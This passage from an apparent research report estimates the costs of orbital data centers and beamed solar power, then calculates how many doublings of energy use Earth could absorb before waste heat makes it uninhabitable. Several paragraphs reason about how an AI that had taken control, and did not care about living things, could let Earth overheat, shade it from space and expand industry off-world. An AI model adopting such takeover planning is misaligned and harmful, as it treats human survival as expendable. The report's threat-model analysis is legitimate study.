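| Orbit, $100 per kg and 17% less mass | 35.0 |
| Orbit, $50 per kg and 54% less mass | 30.3 |

Computing hardware accounts for $25.6 billion in every row. The rest costs $11.2 billion in the cheapest case on Earth and $4.7 billion in the cheapest case in orbit. The cheapest orbital case depends on reusing each Starship about 25 times and roughly halving the mass of the servers, neither of which anyone has done. Forethought expects orbital data centers to remain a small share of computing until at least 2030, but thinks they could compete on cost within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule.

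Nishball and colleagues, writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis in June 2026, are more skeptical. They estimate that an hour on a current AI chip costs $10.91 in orbit and $2.49 on Earth, after allowing for failures. In their main scenario, computing in orbit still costs about 30% more than on Earth in the early 2030s, and the costs become equal around 2040. Even this scenario assumes that engineers largely solve the radiation and reliability problems, and that launches, radiators and solar arrays become much cheaper.

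Van Berkel explains that free sunlight changes the total so little because electricity is a small part of a data center's cost. A one-gigawatt data center on Earth costs $35 billion to $60 billion to build but uses only about $0.6 billion of electricity a year. Five years of free power would save $3 billion, but launching 10,000 tonnes of satellites at $200 per kilogram would cost $2 billion. Data centers in orbit could also avoid some of the cost of cooling equipment. But lasers between satellites carry far less data than the cables in a data center, so van Berkel thinks orbital data centers may suit running finished AI models but are unlikely to compete for training the largest ones.

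In all of these estimates, orbit is too expensive at 2026 launch prices, and the outcome depends on reusable rockets and lighter hardware. The estimates differ mainly in how soon those will arrive. I put more weight on the slower estimate for companies, since the faster one needs several untested things to work at about the same time.

A company's reasons for using orbit also differ from an AI's. Orbit appeals to companies partly because it has no queues for grid connections and no neighbors to object, which would not matter to an AI that had taken control. But companies pay so much for chips that energy hardly affects their total costs. An AI whose factories made chips cheaply would care much more about energy, and so about the stronger sunlight in orbit.

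Low orbit would not support a very large industry. According to the Google study, the dawn-dusk band should have room for terawatts of computing, but humanity already uses about 20 terawatts of energy. Old satellites would also pollute the air as they burned up. Van Berkel describes a US government simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites burned up each year, and the aluminum oxide they left changed temperatures high above the ground by about 1.5 °C. Replacing a million AI1 satellites every five years would burn up about 430,000 tonnes a year. An AI that wanted far more energy would have to collect it farther from Earth.

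### Sending power down to Earth

Satellites could also supply industry on the ground by beaming power down as microwaves. In 2024 NASA's policy office estimated the cost of two designs, each delivering two gigawatts from 2050. Their electricity would cost $0.61 and $1.59 per kilowatt-hour, or 12 to 80 times as much as power from sources on Earth. Launch made up most of the cost. NASA found that much cheaper launches and manufacturing, together with other improvements, could make the designs competitive.

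Even cheap beamed power would not let industry on Earth grow forever, because the energy would arrive from space and turn into heat on the ground, as the energy from a nuclear plant does.

### Where Earth runs out of room

Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. The following count of doublings is this report's own arithmetic from these two figures.

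Earth's temperature is steady only when it radiates as much energy as it receives. Seen from space, it radiates like an object at about 255 K (−18 °C), because much of the radiation comes from high in the cold air. If industry releases extra heat equal to a fraction f of the absorbed sunlight, the temperature rises by about

ΔT = 255 × ((1 + f)^(1/4) − 1)

When f is 1%, this gives 0.64 °C. The extra heat would be about 2.4 watts per square meter of Earth's surface, close to the amount now trapped by the carbon dioxide that people have added to the air. Warmer air holds more water vapor, which traps more heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground, so the final warming could be two or three times as large. The table leaves out these feedbacks and assumes that all the energy comes from fission or fusion.

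| Doublings from today | Energy use, watts | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming before feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 × 10¹⁴ | 0.13% | 0.1 °C |
| 6 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1% | 0.7 °C |
| 8 | 5.1 × 10¹⁵ | 4.3% | 3 °C |
| 10 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 17% | 10 °C |
| 13 | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ | 137% | 61 °C |

If energy use grew as fast as industry, then after about 12.6 doublings industry would release as much heat as Earth absorbs from sunlight. The ten doublings used earlier to illustrate the Earth-first path would warm the planet by about 10 °C, and probably much more with feedbacks. Halving the energy needed per unit of output would delay this warming by one doubling.

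An AI that did not care about living things could let Earth get hotter. But the average surface temperature would pass the boiling point of water after about 14 doublings, even without feedbacks. The AI would gain about eight doublings beyond the 1% mark, but its chips would get harder to cool as Earth warmed.

The AI could also put a shade in space to block some sunlight, so that it could release more heat on Earth. Offsetting six doublings' worth of heat would take a shade of about 1.3 million square kilometers. At ten grams per square meter, the shade would weigh 13 million tonnes. The AI would need a large space industry or a great many rockets before it could raise Earth's heat limit this way.

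### Why ground solar adds less heat

Solar panels on the ground use energy that would mostly have warmed Earth anyway. They add heat only because they are often darker than the surface they cover.

Suppose a desert receives 250 watts of sunlight per square meter and reflects 35% of it, while a solar panel reflects 10%. Each square meter of panel absorbs 62 watts more than the desert would and produces 55 watts of electricity. That electricity becomes heat when used, but it is already counted in the absorbed sunlight, so each joule of electricity adds about 1.1 joules of heat to the planet. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity adds three joules of heat per joule of electricity. Panels floating on the sea would add almost no heat, because the sea already absorbs nearly all the sunlight that reaches it.

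Ground solar is limited by area instead. At an average of 200 watts per square meter and 22% efficiency, panels on a tenth of Earth's land would supply about 33 times the energy humanity uses, enough for five doublings of energy use. Covering all the land would allow a little over eight doublings, and covering the sea as well about ten. Electricity does more useful work than the same energy in fuel, which might add another doubling. But the panels would compete for land with farms, forests and people long before they covered all of it.

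### How long Earth's advantage could last

If energy use doubled every year, Earth would reach the 1% mark in six years, and industry's heat would match absorbed sunlight in less than thirteen. Growth would probably start more slowly. In the schedule taken earlier from Binder's model, the first three doublings take 7.7 years in total, and each one after that takes about 1.3 years. Earth would then reach those two points after about 12 and 20 years. Its head start would therefore last roughly one to two decades.

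Faster growth would use it up sooner. With the accelerating growth that Davidson and Hadshar expect, thirteen doublings could take less than six years. Their quick estimate in *The industrial explosion* is that robots could be doubling in less than a day by the time Earth could hold no more of them. They start from today's small number of robots, so their count includes many more doublings than one that starts from humanity's total energy use.

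Earth's heat limit also caps how much time an AI can save by growing on Earth before expanding into space. If doubling takes one year on Earth and two in space, each doubling on Earth saves a year. An AI that kept warming from its own heat below about 1 °C, before climate feedbacks, could save six years, and one that accepted catastrophic warming could save about thirteen. After that, further growth in energy use would have to happen in space, however much cheaper it was to build on Earth.

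Energy use could grow far more in space than on Earth. The Sun's total output is about 44 doublings above what humanity uses now, so more than 30 doublings would remain after Earth reached its heat limit.
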